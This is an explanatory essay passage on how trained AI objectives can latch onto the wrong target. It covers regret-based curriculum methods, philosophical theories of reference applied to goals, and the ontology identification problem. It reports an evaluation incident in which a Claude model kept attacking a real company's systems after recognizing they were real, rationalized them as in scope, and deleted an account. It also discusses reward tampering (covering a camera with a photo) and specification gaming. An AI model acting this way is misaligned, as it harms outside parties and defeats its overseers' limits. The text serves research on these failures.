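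Theorem 1 shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether training produces it also depends on which target is easier to learn. A share above the tolerance doesn't guarantee success either. If α is 0.1 and ε is still 0.01, a policy could pursue the proxy goal in a tenth of the distinguishing levels and lose at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in training. If it later meets only levels like that tenth, it again loses more than 0.9.

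### Judging a policy by its worst level

The alternative is to choose the policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible:

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ).

This rule, minimax regret, goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their version minimax expected regret because returns can depend on chance. A policy counts as trained if its maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable maximum. According to Theorem 2, every such policy has an average return within ε of the best possible after the shift, whatever α and β are.

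The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally, with zero regret, in every level. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore 0, and any policy that counts as trained has a regret of at most ε in each level. Its average regret is also at most ε, however common each kind of level becomes, because an average can't exceed the highest value.

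In the example with C = 0.9, the mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret above 0.9 in every distinguishing level. With a tolerance of 0.01, this mouse doesn't count as trained, even if only one level in a million is distinguishing. Nobody has to identify the proxy goal, because the rule excludes any policy with high regret, whatever the cause. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must satisfy the minimax regret condition.

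Part of the contrast between the theorems comes from how they use ε. Staying within 0.01 of the best return in the worst level is a much stricter requirement than doing so on average, and Theorem 2 doesn't show that training can achieve it.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't observe the whole level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and opening either door ends the run. The agent can only guess, which gives it a regret of 0.5. The lowest achievable maximum regret is then 0.5 instead of 0. A policy with a tolerance of 0.01 could therefore also lose up to 0.51 in ordinary mazes, where it could have lost nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the rule so that it keeps reducing regret in the other levels once the maximum regret can't fall further.

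### How an adversary finds the levels

No training program can check every maze. Methods based on minimax regret use an adversary, a part of the program that searches for levels where the current policy has high regret. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced one such method, PAIRED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. PAIRED trains the adversary together with a protagonist, whose policy the developer wants to use, and an antagonist, which helps estimate the protagonist's regret. Each round has four steps.

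1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments, it placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

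If the antagonist earns 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2, the adversary receives 0.6. If the goal is walled in, both agents earn 0, so the adversary gains nothing by building impossible levels. Among levels the protagonist fails, the adversary gains more from easy ones, because the antagonist finishes them faster and earns more. As the protagonist masters the easy levels, the adversary has to build harder ones.

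An adversary that only minimized the agent's return would score best by producing impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with the cheese in the corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the adversary's levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels the adversary started from. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

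In two difficult human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never reached it. The mazes contained no competing target, so these tests measured how well the agents could navigate.

Later methods select levels without training a second network to build them. Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, regularly samples new levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent then trains on the stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret.

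### Results in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared PLR⊥ and ACCEL with domain randomization, the standard method, which samples every training level at random from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in that mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. After training, they tested the agents separately on distinguishing levels and ordinary levels.

| Game and true goal | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that random sampling needed |
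|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner: reach the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish: reach the cheese | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1% |
| Keys and chests: open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, agents trained by random sampling still did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys, so they had kept their skills but pursued the wrong target.

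The regret-based methods usually succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded at lower shares. The best combination was ACCEL given the exact highest possible return for each level, which a separate program calculated by finding the shortest routes. It succeeded in all three games at every share above zero.

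The smallest share of distinguishing levels is 1 in 100,000. The published training settings imply that ACCEL sampled about 1.6 million new levels per run in the cheese games, so at that share only about 16 would have been distinguishing. ACCEL produced more of them by editing levels. The edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but not the cheese, so an edited copy of a distinguishing level usually remained distinguishing.

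In the dish game, agents trained by random sampling at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped failing when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because longer training should reduce ε. But at lower shares, even 1,500 million steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step, but this added far less time than the extra steps random sampling needed here.

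The share of distinguishing levels that random sampling needs also depends on how easily an agent can learn the proxy. In the main experiments with the dish, the researchers deliberately repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input and gave the cheese's position only once. When they gave both positions once, even random sampling was fairly reliable at small shares. So the thresholds in the table describe these games and aren't a general rule for how many distinguishing levels a developer should include.

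None of the methods fully achieved the guarantee in Theorem 2. For each combination of method and share, the researchers tested one trained agent with the cheese in 122 different places in the same maze. Agents trained with better methods reached the cheese in more places, but some still had "blind spots", isolated places where they failed to get it. A high average return can hide these failures in testing, just as it can hide the wrong goal in training.

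### If the simulator leaves the situation out

Theorem 2 covers only levels that the adversary can propose. If a simulator always puts Ada at her desk, no adversary can build a level that shows whether the office robot is going to Ada or to the desk. A robot that goes to the desk has no regret in any available level, so it satisfies the minimax regret rule.

The results at a share of zero confirm this. PLR⊥ and the main version of ACCEL failed when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, because neither could create them. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese, it learned the true goal even from a mix in which the cheese was always in the corner. So the designer can leave distinguishing levels out of the training mix only if the program can generate them.

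Partial coverage can also help. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only in a limited area around the corner. In some cases, regret-based methods still produced agents that could find it anywhere in the maze, while random sampling did poorly for every size of area. Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee this generalization, since it covers only places where the adversary could put the cheese.

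When no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and others in which the agent detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do. Asking carries some penalty.

### If the reward is wrong in rare levels

Regret-based training relies on the reward most heavily in unusual situations, where a detector is also most likely to be wrong. In the office example where Ada hangs up her badge and leaves, D fires on 90 steps for a robot that stays with the badge and on 30 steps for one that stays with Ada, so staying with Ada has a regret of 60 steps as measured by D. An adversary that searches for high regret would propose this situation often, and training would teach the robot to stay with the badge.

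So the same search that prevents goal misgeneralization under a correct reward could increase specification gaming under a faulty one. Random sampling might have included so few of these days that the robot never learned to exploit them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare levels. They suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in those levels, an idea related to inverse reward design.

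### If the regret estimate is wrong

A training program usually can't calculate the highest possible return in a level. In the more realistic version of their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest return that the agent had ever achieved there:

estimated regret = best return so far − current average return.

This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well in the level. Suppose an agent in the keys-and-chests game spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one of three chests in every run. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but its best and average returns are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0. In a level with many chests, where it opens three in its best run and two on average, the estimated regret is 1. The adversary would choose the second level, although the first shows the mistake more clearly.

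ACCEL did worse than random sampling in this game when it used the estimate. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent was unlikely to open enough of them by chance to reveal what it was missing. The researchers suspect that level editing worsened ACCEL's results by giving it more ways to follow the misleading estimates. ACCEL had performed best with exact returns, so most of its advantage depended on information that developers rarely have.

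More recent methods still rely on substitutes for regret. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that chooses levels using errors in the agent's predictions of its rewards. This could miss a mistake the agent makes consistently. An agent that always goes to the corner may correctly predict that it will earn nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, so its prediction error would be small even though its regret would be large.

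PAIRED's antagonist gives another estimate of the highest possible return, but it can make the same mistake as the protagonist. If both agents go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, both earn nothing and the estimated regret is 0. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist have jointly found their best response to the protagonist. This rules out the shared mistake, because the adversary and antagonist could do better together if the adversary built a level with the cheese elsewhere and the antagonist fetched it. Without joint coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, so both may still have learned the wrong target.

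PAIRED's estimate can also be far too high. In early experiments with simulated robots, the adversary applied forces to a robot's joints as the robot tried to move. According to Dharna and colleagues, training failed because the adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart. It pushed the protagonist noticeably harder and made the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between the two agents' returns, and training rewarded both the adversary and the antagonist for a wider gap.

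Suppose the antagonist earns 1,000 points with almost no interference and the protagonist earns 100 under strong forces. The estimated regret is 900. But if the best policy could earn only 150 under those forces, the protagonist's true regret is 50. The estimate compares returns from two different levels, so the adversary can raise it without finding any weakness in the protagonist.

Dennis and colleagues never fully determined how the adversary recognized the agents. The two agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions the adversary could recognize.

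One argument Abdel Sadek and colleagues make for their approach is that they expect more capable systems to be better adversaries, and therefore better at finding the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. That should hold if the adversary's reward is the true regret, but if the reward is an estimate, a more capable adversary may also find better ways to inflate it.

In Dennis and colleagues' published robot experiments, the adversary observed only the time step and applied the same forces to both agents, so it could no longer push one harder than the other, but it also couldn't adapt the forces to what the robot was doing. With this design, PAIRED agents coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction than agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reported that further changes, including a bonus for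 less predictable choices, brought PAIRED's performance close to that of PLR⊥ and ACCEL in driving, maze and walking tasks.

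## When a name picks out a different thing

Regret-based training relies on a reward function that is correct in every level an adversary can build. When an objective contains a name, the designer has to decide what the name refers to in those levels before writing the function. For the office robot, "next to Ada" could mean next to the engineer or next to whoever holds her job, and in every training run these were the same person. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how a name comes to refer to one thing, and their main theories correspond to different ways of building a detector.

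### By description or by causal link

Bertrand Russell's 1905 paper "On Denoting" analyses phrases such as "the head of the lab". On his account, "The head of the lab is in Geneva" means that exactly one thing heads the lab and that this thing is in Geneva:

∃x [H(x) ∧ ∀y (H(y) → y = x) ∧ G(x)].

H(x) means that x heads the lab, and G(x) means that x is in Geneva. The formula contains no name, so anyone who fits the description can make it true, and it is false if two people share the post. Russell thought that ordinary names were shortened descriptions, so "Aristotle" might stand for "the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great".

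Saul Kripke attacked this view in 1970 lectures later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen it. If "Gödel" meant "the person who proved incompleteness", those people would be talking about Schmidt when they used the name. Kripke thought they would still be talking about Gödel. On his account, someone names a particular thing, and others pick up the name and intend to use it for the same thing. The name refers to that thing in every possible situation where the thing exists, which Kripke called rigid designation.

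Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have described the liquid they called "water" in the same way. Putnam concluded that they were still referring to different liquids, because each group's word was connected to the liquid on its own planet.

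A detector can work in either way. If it searches a camera image for clear liquid in a glass, it relies on a description, so it would also fire on XYZ. A detector that reads a serial number stamped into a machine relies on a link to that particular machine. Ada's badge was supposed to work like the serial number, but it was linked to her only while she wore it. Ordinary names can also come to refer to something else. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and that Europeans came to use it for the island by mistake.

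### Obeying the head of the lab

An objective such as "obey the head of the lab" has at least two readings. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the system should obey whoever heads the lab at the time. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), it should obey the particular person who headed the lab when the designer gave the order. Let H(x, t) mean that x heads the lab at time t, O(x, t) that the system obeys x at time t, and t₀ the time of the order. The readings are then

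de dicto: ∀t ∀x [H(x, t) → O(x, t)],

de re: ∃x [H(x, t₀) ∧ ∀t O(x, t)].

The distinction is closely related to an older puzzle about swapping one name for another. If Mara heads the lab, a student who wants to meet the head of the lab may not want to meet Mara, because he doesn't know that she heads it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* traces this puzzle to an 1892 paper by Gottlob Frege, and its modern discussion to W. V. Quine.

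In an invented example, Mara heads the lab in all 10,000 training runs. The system earns 1 point whenever it follows her order instead of a colleague's conflicting one. The table shows whom it would obey under each of four rules it could have learned.

| What the system learned to obey | Training | Nils replaces Mara, who stays on as a researcher | The same, but the staff directory still lists Mara | Mara leaves, Nils takes over, and an intern also called Mara arrives |
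|---|---|---|---|---|
| This particular person | Mara | Mara | Mara | Nobody |
| Whoever heads the lab | Mara | Nils | Nils | Nils |
| Whoever the directory lists as head | Mara | Nils | Mara | Nils |
| Whoever is called Mara | Mara | Mara | Mara | The intern |

All four rules earn 10,000 points in training. Suppose Mara and Nils give conflicting orders on each of the 100 days after he replaces her. If the reward code checks whether the person giving the order currently holds the post, "whoever heads the lab" earns 100 points and "this particular person" earns 0. If the code checks for Mara's employee number instead, the scores are reversed. A designer who had never thought about a handover could have written either version, because both pass every test in training.

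Adding handovers to the training runs would separate the rules, but it would teach the intended one only if the reward code already used the right reading. Which reading is right depends on what the designer wants. The de dicto version allows orderly succession, but it also gives control of the system to anyone who seizes the post, and it would require the system to obey itself if the lab made it acting head. The de re version avoids both problems, but it keeps a former head in charge and leaves the system with nobody to obey when she retires.

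A system can also have the right objective and be wrong about the date. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, argues that an agent needs thoughts about "now" to act, but not thoughts about "me". The first half of this claim fits the lab well. A language model whose training data ended before the handover may keep following Mara because it has no information that Nils has replaced her. This looks the same as loyalty to Mara until someone tells the model about Nils. If the model then switches to Nils, it was following whoever holds the post.

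The online post *can questions rigidly designate intentions* illustrates a limit of such tests with a creature called Fred that goes after red food. An observer turns the food blue. If Fred keeps chasing red things for a while and then changes his behavior, red was only a proxy for something else. But the observer can't confirm what Fred is after without testing every possible variation in his surroundings. Similarly, a model that switches to Nils may be following whoever holds the position of head, whoever the directory lists, or whoever its user most recently described as the head.

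### "Me", and values copied from people

Mara could also have given the order as "obey me". The system would then have to replace "me" with Mara, since copying the sentence unchanged would lead it to obey itself. Attitudes that involve "me" are called *de se* ("about oneself"). Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives the example of a man who sees himself in a mirror, wearing a stained collar, and thinks he is looking at someone else. He believes "that man's collar is stained", but he has no reason to check his own collar until he also believes "my collar is stained". David Lewis and Roderick Chisholm concluded that what a person believes or wants is a property, such as having a clean collar, rather than a proposition about a particular man.

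Whether an objective refers to the individual pursuing it by name or as "me" matters when someone copies the objective. Suppose a company trains warehouse robot 7 to keep a battery charged. The learned policy could refer to "robot 7's battery" or to "my battery", and both lead to the same behavior in training. The company then copies the policy into robot 8. If the policy refers to "robot 7's battery", robot 8 looks for robot 7 and plugs it in, but if it refers to "my battery", robot 8 charges itself. The "my battery" version is a de se objective, which has the form R(w, i), where w is the state of the world and i is the individual pursuing the objective. Copying it from i to j turns R(w, i) into R(w, j), even though nobody has edited it.

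Goetz asks in *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* what happens when people copy human values that refer to oneself into an AI. The argument starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. The system would soon notice that humans care mostly about humans, and could interpret this in three ways.

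| Reading | What a person cares about | What an AI with the same value would care about |
|---|---|---|
| De re | Humans, as one particular species | Humans |
| De dicto | Anything that meets some standard, as humans do | Anything that meets the standard, possibly AIs |
| De se | "Us", the person's own kind | AIs |

Goetz considers the de re reading implausible because it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had picked their own species by chance. The de se reading requires no coincidence and fits evolutionary theory, so Goetz thinks it is the most likely. Designers could try to replace every "us" with a direct reference to humans, but Goetz objects that the values would then lose their justification and the AI would probably hold them dogmatically. Learning might still adjust the copied values until they produced the right behavior, but Goetz isn't sure this is possible.

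People may care about humans because humans raised them, a possibility that the argument from coincidence leaves out. A gosling similarly follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. The mechanism depends on where the gosling is, but the resulting attachment is to one particular animal. Suppose three explanations are equally likely at first: people care about a species chosen at random from 1,000, they care about "us", or they become attached to the kind of creature that raised them. Under the first, the probability that humans care about humans is 0.001, and under the other two it is nearly 1. Given that humans do care about humans, the first explanation has a probability of about 0.05% and the others about 50% each. The coincidence is therefore evidence against a random choice of species, but not against a de re attachment that has a cause.

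A reader who replied to *On my AI Fable* doubted that this was an actual problem for inverse reinforcement learning, and there is a good case for that view, because a system can infer a value without adopting it. A system that watches a woman make herself breakfast can infer that she wants breakfast for herself. The designer can then have it maximize R(w, i) with i fixed as the woman, so that it makes breakfast for her and doesn't try to get any for itself.

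Systems that learn by imitation are more exposed to this problem, because nobody fixes i for them. A language model trains on text in which "we" usually means some group of humans, so the text rarely separates "protect us" from "protect humans", just as the training runs never separated Mara from her post. Goetz's concern about the de dicto reading also seems justified. If people teach an AI that humans matter because they are intelligent, the AI may find that other AIs meet this standard better than humans do.

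A value may not need its original justification to work well. Another reader of *On my AI Fable* objected that people have many irrational desires and treasure them anyway. A trained system might handle such desires differently, but the human case shows that a mind can keep a value it can't justify.

### A fictional company with a real namesake

An agent can also attach a name to the wrong thing while carrying out an instruction. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed a serious case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. A model was taking a capture-the-flag test, in which it had to break into a simulated company's systems and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test and given the fictional company a name that was also the domain name of an active website.

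The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and did not limit where the model could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither firm knew this.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Four of the six runs involved were part of the shared-name incident, all with Claude Opus 4.7. In each of the four, the model had trouble with its simulated target, found the real company online and mistook it for the target. It eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop in any of the four runs. In two of them, it then argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

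Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the most aggressive run in detail and calls the two names "nearly identical". The model spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target without finding the flag, which was the name of a user of the company's chat application. When it found the real company, it wrote that the website was real and that it could reach it from its workstation. It later counted 433 users, called them real, and then considered which of their names was the flag. It also deleted a user's account.

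The company's name came from a task prompt, so the incident is evidence of how an agent interprets a name in an instruction. The name wasn't part of a training reward, so the incident isn't evidence of what an agent learns to pursue when a reward depends on a name.

On Kripke's account, the name in the prompt referred to the fictional company because Irregular had introduced the name for it. The real company had acquired its name independently, but it fitted a description that the model could easily have formed, "the company with this name that I can reach from here". Russell's analysis requires exactly one thing to fit such a description, and two did. Checking for a second match would have revealed the ambiguity.

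### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had received false information about their surroundings, and Anthropic thought they were arguably reasonable to believe that the systems they found were simulated. It also thought that a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept the model off the internet.

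This explanation fits the shared-name incident poorly, because Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real. In September, Anthropic took a more critical view, attributing the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness and acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. It found that Opus 4.7 had treated the real company as in scope because it was reachable and had the same name, and had almost never questioned that assumption.

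The researchers stopped copies of the run at various points and asked the model about its target. In 89% of cases it answered that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When they asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it had none. On average, it gave a 27% probability that the system had been built for the exercise, 47% that it belonged to a real company cooperating with the organizers, and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated company.

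By these estimates, the attack was not worth the risk. Let b be the benefit of pursuing the flag on a system that is in scope, and h the harm of attacking an unrelated company. Attacking is worthwhile only if 0.74b > 0.25h, which means the harm must be less than about three times the benefit. Breaking into a stranger's systems is surely much more than three times as bad as failing a test exercise. The model gave these figures only when asked, so it may not have considered them during the run. But a mistaken belief that the company was in scope does not fully excuse the attack.

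Anthropic also edited the record of the run and let the model continue from the edited version, to see which information would have changed its behavior.

| Information added | Runs in which the model acted on the real company's system | Runs with more than reading, such as changing data or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
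| A notice on the company's system that prohibited access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator that prohibited access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made little. The model apparently had the right referent for "the company I am accessing" but was wrong about whether its task covered that company. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than the percentages, because the replays began partway through a run, after the model had been carrying out attacks for a long time, and Anthropic used language models to classify the results.

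Newer models did better in a similar test, where each replay started at the point where Opus 4.7 found the real company. Opus 4.7 held back on the next turn in only about 17% of replays, Claude Opus 5 in nearly half, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. The newer models were continuing another model's work for a single turn, so this doesn't show how they would behave over a whole run.

In one of the other incidents, an internal research model ended its attack because it recognized the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed the run from this point, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. After they replaced the name with a fictitious one or made other identifying details look fake, it never backed off.

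Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. This would be a useful check, since Anthropic has a stake in how people classify them. METR's later publications on Anthropic come from other work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, is based solely on the company's August risk report. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

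### Making the name less ambiguous

A statement of scope at the start of the prompt might not have been enough, because it could have lost much of its effect by the time Opus 4.7 found the real company, about 1,800 actions later. In the September experiments, Anthropic replayed another incident and inserted a reminder that only systems and accounts explicitly named in the task were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the shared-name incident.

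That wording would also have fit this case poorly. The model could have argued that the task explicitly named the real company, since the names were the same. A list of permitted network addresses would have been clearer. The test's designers could also have checked beforehand whether a real company used the name.

Agents face the same ambiguity in everyday tasks. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to Alex, and the address book has two Alexes. The assistant is 90% sure which one the user means. Asking takes the user a minute, and sorting out a contract sent to the wrong person takes an hour. Guessing therefore wastes an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the assistant should ask. It should send the contract without asking only if it is more than 59/60, or about 98.3%, sure.

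Ordinary testing can easily miss an assistant that never asks which person is meant. Suppose 2% of tasks involve a duplicate name, and the assistant always chooses the first match, which is right half the time. It fails 1% of tasks, so it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing a 100-task test without a mistake. If everyone in the test has a different name, the fault will never show up.

Employee numbers, account numbers and full file paths remove this kind of ambiguity, and a program can check them exactly. They stop working if someone reassigns them, as the office manager did with badge 417, or if the system no longer represents the world in terms of the things they identify.

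## Naming a thing for a system whose picture of the world changes

An employee number identifies a person exactly, but only for a system whose model of the world contains people. A system's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. A designer who writes an objective in one ontology can't be sure what the objective will refer to after the system has learned another.

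The standard example is the diamond maximizer, a thought experiment associated with the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a website of explanations about AI alignment, poses it as a programming exercise. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The program has unlimited computing power and no rivals. Diamond avoids the difficulty of describing human values, because it seems to have an exact definition:

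U(w) = the number of carbon atoms in world w with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms.

The designer may still not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of or how the system's model represents them.

### Rewarding the picture

Arbital uses AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, to explain why the designer can't get around these two gaps by rewarding what the system's camera shows. AIXI considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its observations and rewards, and relies most on those that have predicted well so far. The designer can interpret the programs' outputs, because they are predictions of what the camera will send. But nothing inside the programs is labeled "diamond", so the reward can depend only on the outputs. An agent maximizing this reward could build a machine that takes over the camera and shows it pictures of diamonds, much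 as the NetHack agent hallucinated the Oracle.

One advantage of defining rewards on sensory input is that the set of possible inputs stays the same however much the agent's theories change, as De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An objective about camera images would therefore remain well defined after any change in the agent's physics, but it would still be about the images rather than the things they show.

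A better judge of the images doesn't remove the problem. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, imagined a reward function that gives each camera image the score a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. Even this judge has to give the same score to two states of the world that produce the same image, like a real grasp and a gripper hovering in front of the object. If 99% of images of a full vault normally come from real diamonds, the judge gives such an image 0.99. An agent that tapes a photograph of the full vault over the lens then gets 0.99 on every step. The judge can't lower that score without also lowering it for real diamonds.

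Turner limited the argument to capable, farsighted agents that can't observe the whole world. If the agent observes the full state, a suitable reward function can exist, and richer observations probably reduce the problem. Methods that grade a whole stretch of behaviour also have more evidence to use, since that stretch may show the agent reaching for the tape.

He later withdrew the argument's assumption that a reward function gives an agent its goal. He now describes reward as a signal that changes the agent's network during training. The point about identical images still holds for an agent that maximizes its reward, but a trained agent may have learned to pursue something else.

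### Finding carbon in a model

The alternative is to define the objective on the system's model of the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed this for agents that learn their models from experience. Such an agent can predict that taping a photograph over the lens adds no diamonds to the world it models, so it has no reason to do it. Hibbard noted that designers commonly defined objectives on models they had programmed themselves, but he considered the idea new for learned models.

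The job is easy with a programmed model. Suppose the model stores each atom as a number for its type, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A few lines of code can then count the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. In a learned model, the same information may be spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers. The system may also represent a stone as a single object and have no entries for atoms.

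For AIXI, the search could be extremely hard. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which one of AIXI's best programs simulates a universe where an advanced civilization evolves and tries to predict AIXI's observations. To count the real diamonds, the designer's code would have to find that simulated civilization and then its concept of diamond.

One suggestion is to restrict the system to models that people know how to search, such as networks of causes and effects. The objective could then refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond". This helps, but a photograph taped over the lens can also cause such a picture, so the designer would still have to specify which cause counts. Arbital adds that the most natural causal network might simulate some other program, which would hide the diamonds again.

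### When atoms turn out to have parts

Suppose the designer instead fixes the ontology by building the agent around the physics of 1900. Every hypothesis the agent considers describes a universe made of indivisible atoms, so the code that counts diamonds works on all of them. The agent then observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments.

When people learned that atoms have parts, they concluded that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and electrons around it. This agent can't draw that conclusion because none of its hypotheses contains protons. According to Arbital, the simplest explanation left to it is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer, and nobody knows what that would lead it to do in ours.

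Giving the agent better hypotheses doesn't help if the objective stays the same. Let p be the probability it assigns to universes of indivisible atoms, and suppose that its objective gives the same value c to every other universe, because the code finds nothing to count there. The expected value of an action a is then

p · (expected diamond after a, if atoms are indivisible) + (1 − p) · c.

The second term is the same for every action, so an agent that believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that indivisible atoms exist makes the same choices as one that is certain they exist.

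The common-sense remedy is to restate the old objective in terms of the new physics, which Arbital calls utility rebinding. But the new physics includes distinctions that the old objective doesn't cover. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons, and the old objective doesn't specify whether a diamond made of it counts. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people think of minds as collections of abilities, they have to decide which abilities matter, and more facts about chimpanzees won't settle that.

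The agent could ask its programmers, but only if it can still find them. An objective that identifies programmers as things made of carbon atoms has the same fault as the diamond objective.

The connection could break even without new physics. A system is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers anything about quarks, and the code that counts 6s stops working as soon as the model stores atoms in a different format.

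### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposed a procedure for rebinding in models with a finite number of states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state s a probability distribution over the old states o. The value of a new state is then

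U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U₀(o),

summed over all the old states.

To find φ, the program also looks for a map ψ from old states to new ones. It adjusts the two maps together until these conditions hold as nearly as possible for every action:

ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ, φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ, A₀φ ≈ A₁, A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

The first condition means the agent can predict an action's effect by translating a new state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. The second is the same test in the opposite direction, and the other two require both models to predict the same sensor readings. The program measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions agree and grows as they become more different.

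In an invented example, a laboratory agent's model has two states, graphite (worth 0) and diamond (worth 1). Pressing the sample turns graphite into diamond and leaves diamond unchanged. Heating it always produces graphite. The camera shows graphite as dull and diamond as sparkling. The programmers then give the agent a finer model, in which pressing graphite produces carbon-12 diamond or carbon-14 diamond with equal probability. Pressing leaves either kind of diamond unchanged, and both look the same to the camera.

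| New state | Old state under φ | Translated value |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Graphite, with probability 1 | 0 |
| Carbon-12 diamond | Diamond, with probability 1 | 1 |
| Carbon-14 diamond | Diamond, with probability 1 | 1 |

In the other direction, ψ turns "diamond" into each kind with probability ½. Every prediction then matches exactly, except for pressing something that is already diamond. The new model predicts that carbon-12 stays carbon-12, but translating into the old model and back loses the isotope and gives odds of 50:50. The mismatch is log₂ 2 = 1 bit for each kind of diamond, and no other pair of maps brings the total below 2 bits.

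So carbon-14 counts in full without anyone having to decide that it should. The calculation uses only how the states respond to actions and what the sensors show. One of de Blanc's requirements is that the names of the states make no difference. If the third state were an imitation that looked the same on camera and responded the same way to pressing and heating, it would also be worth 1.

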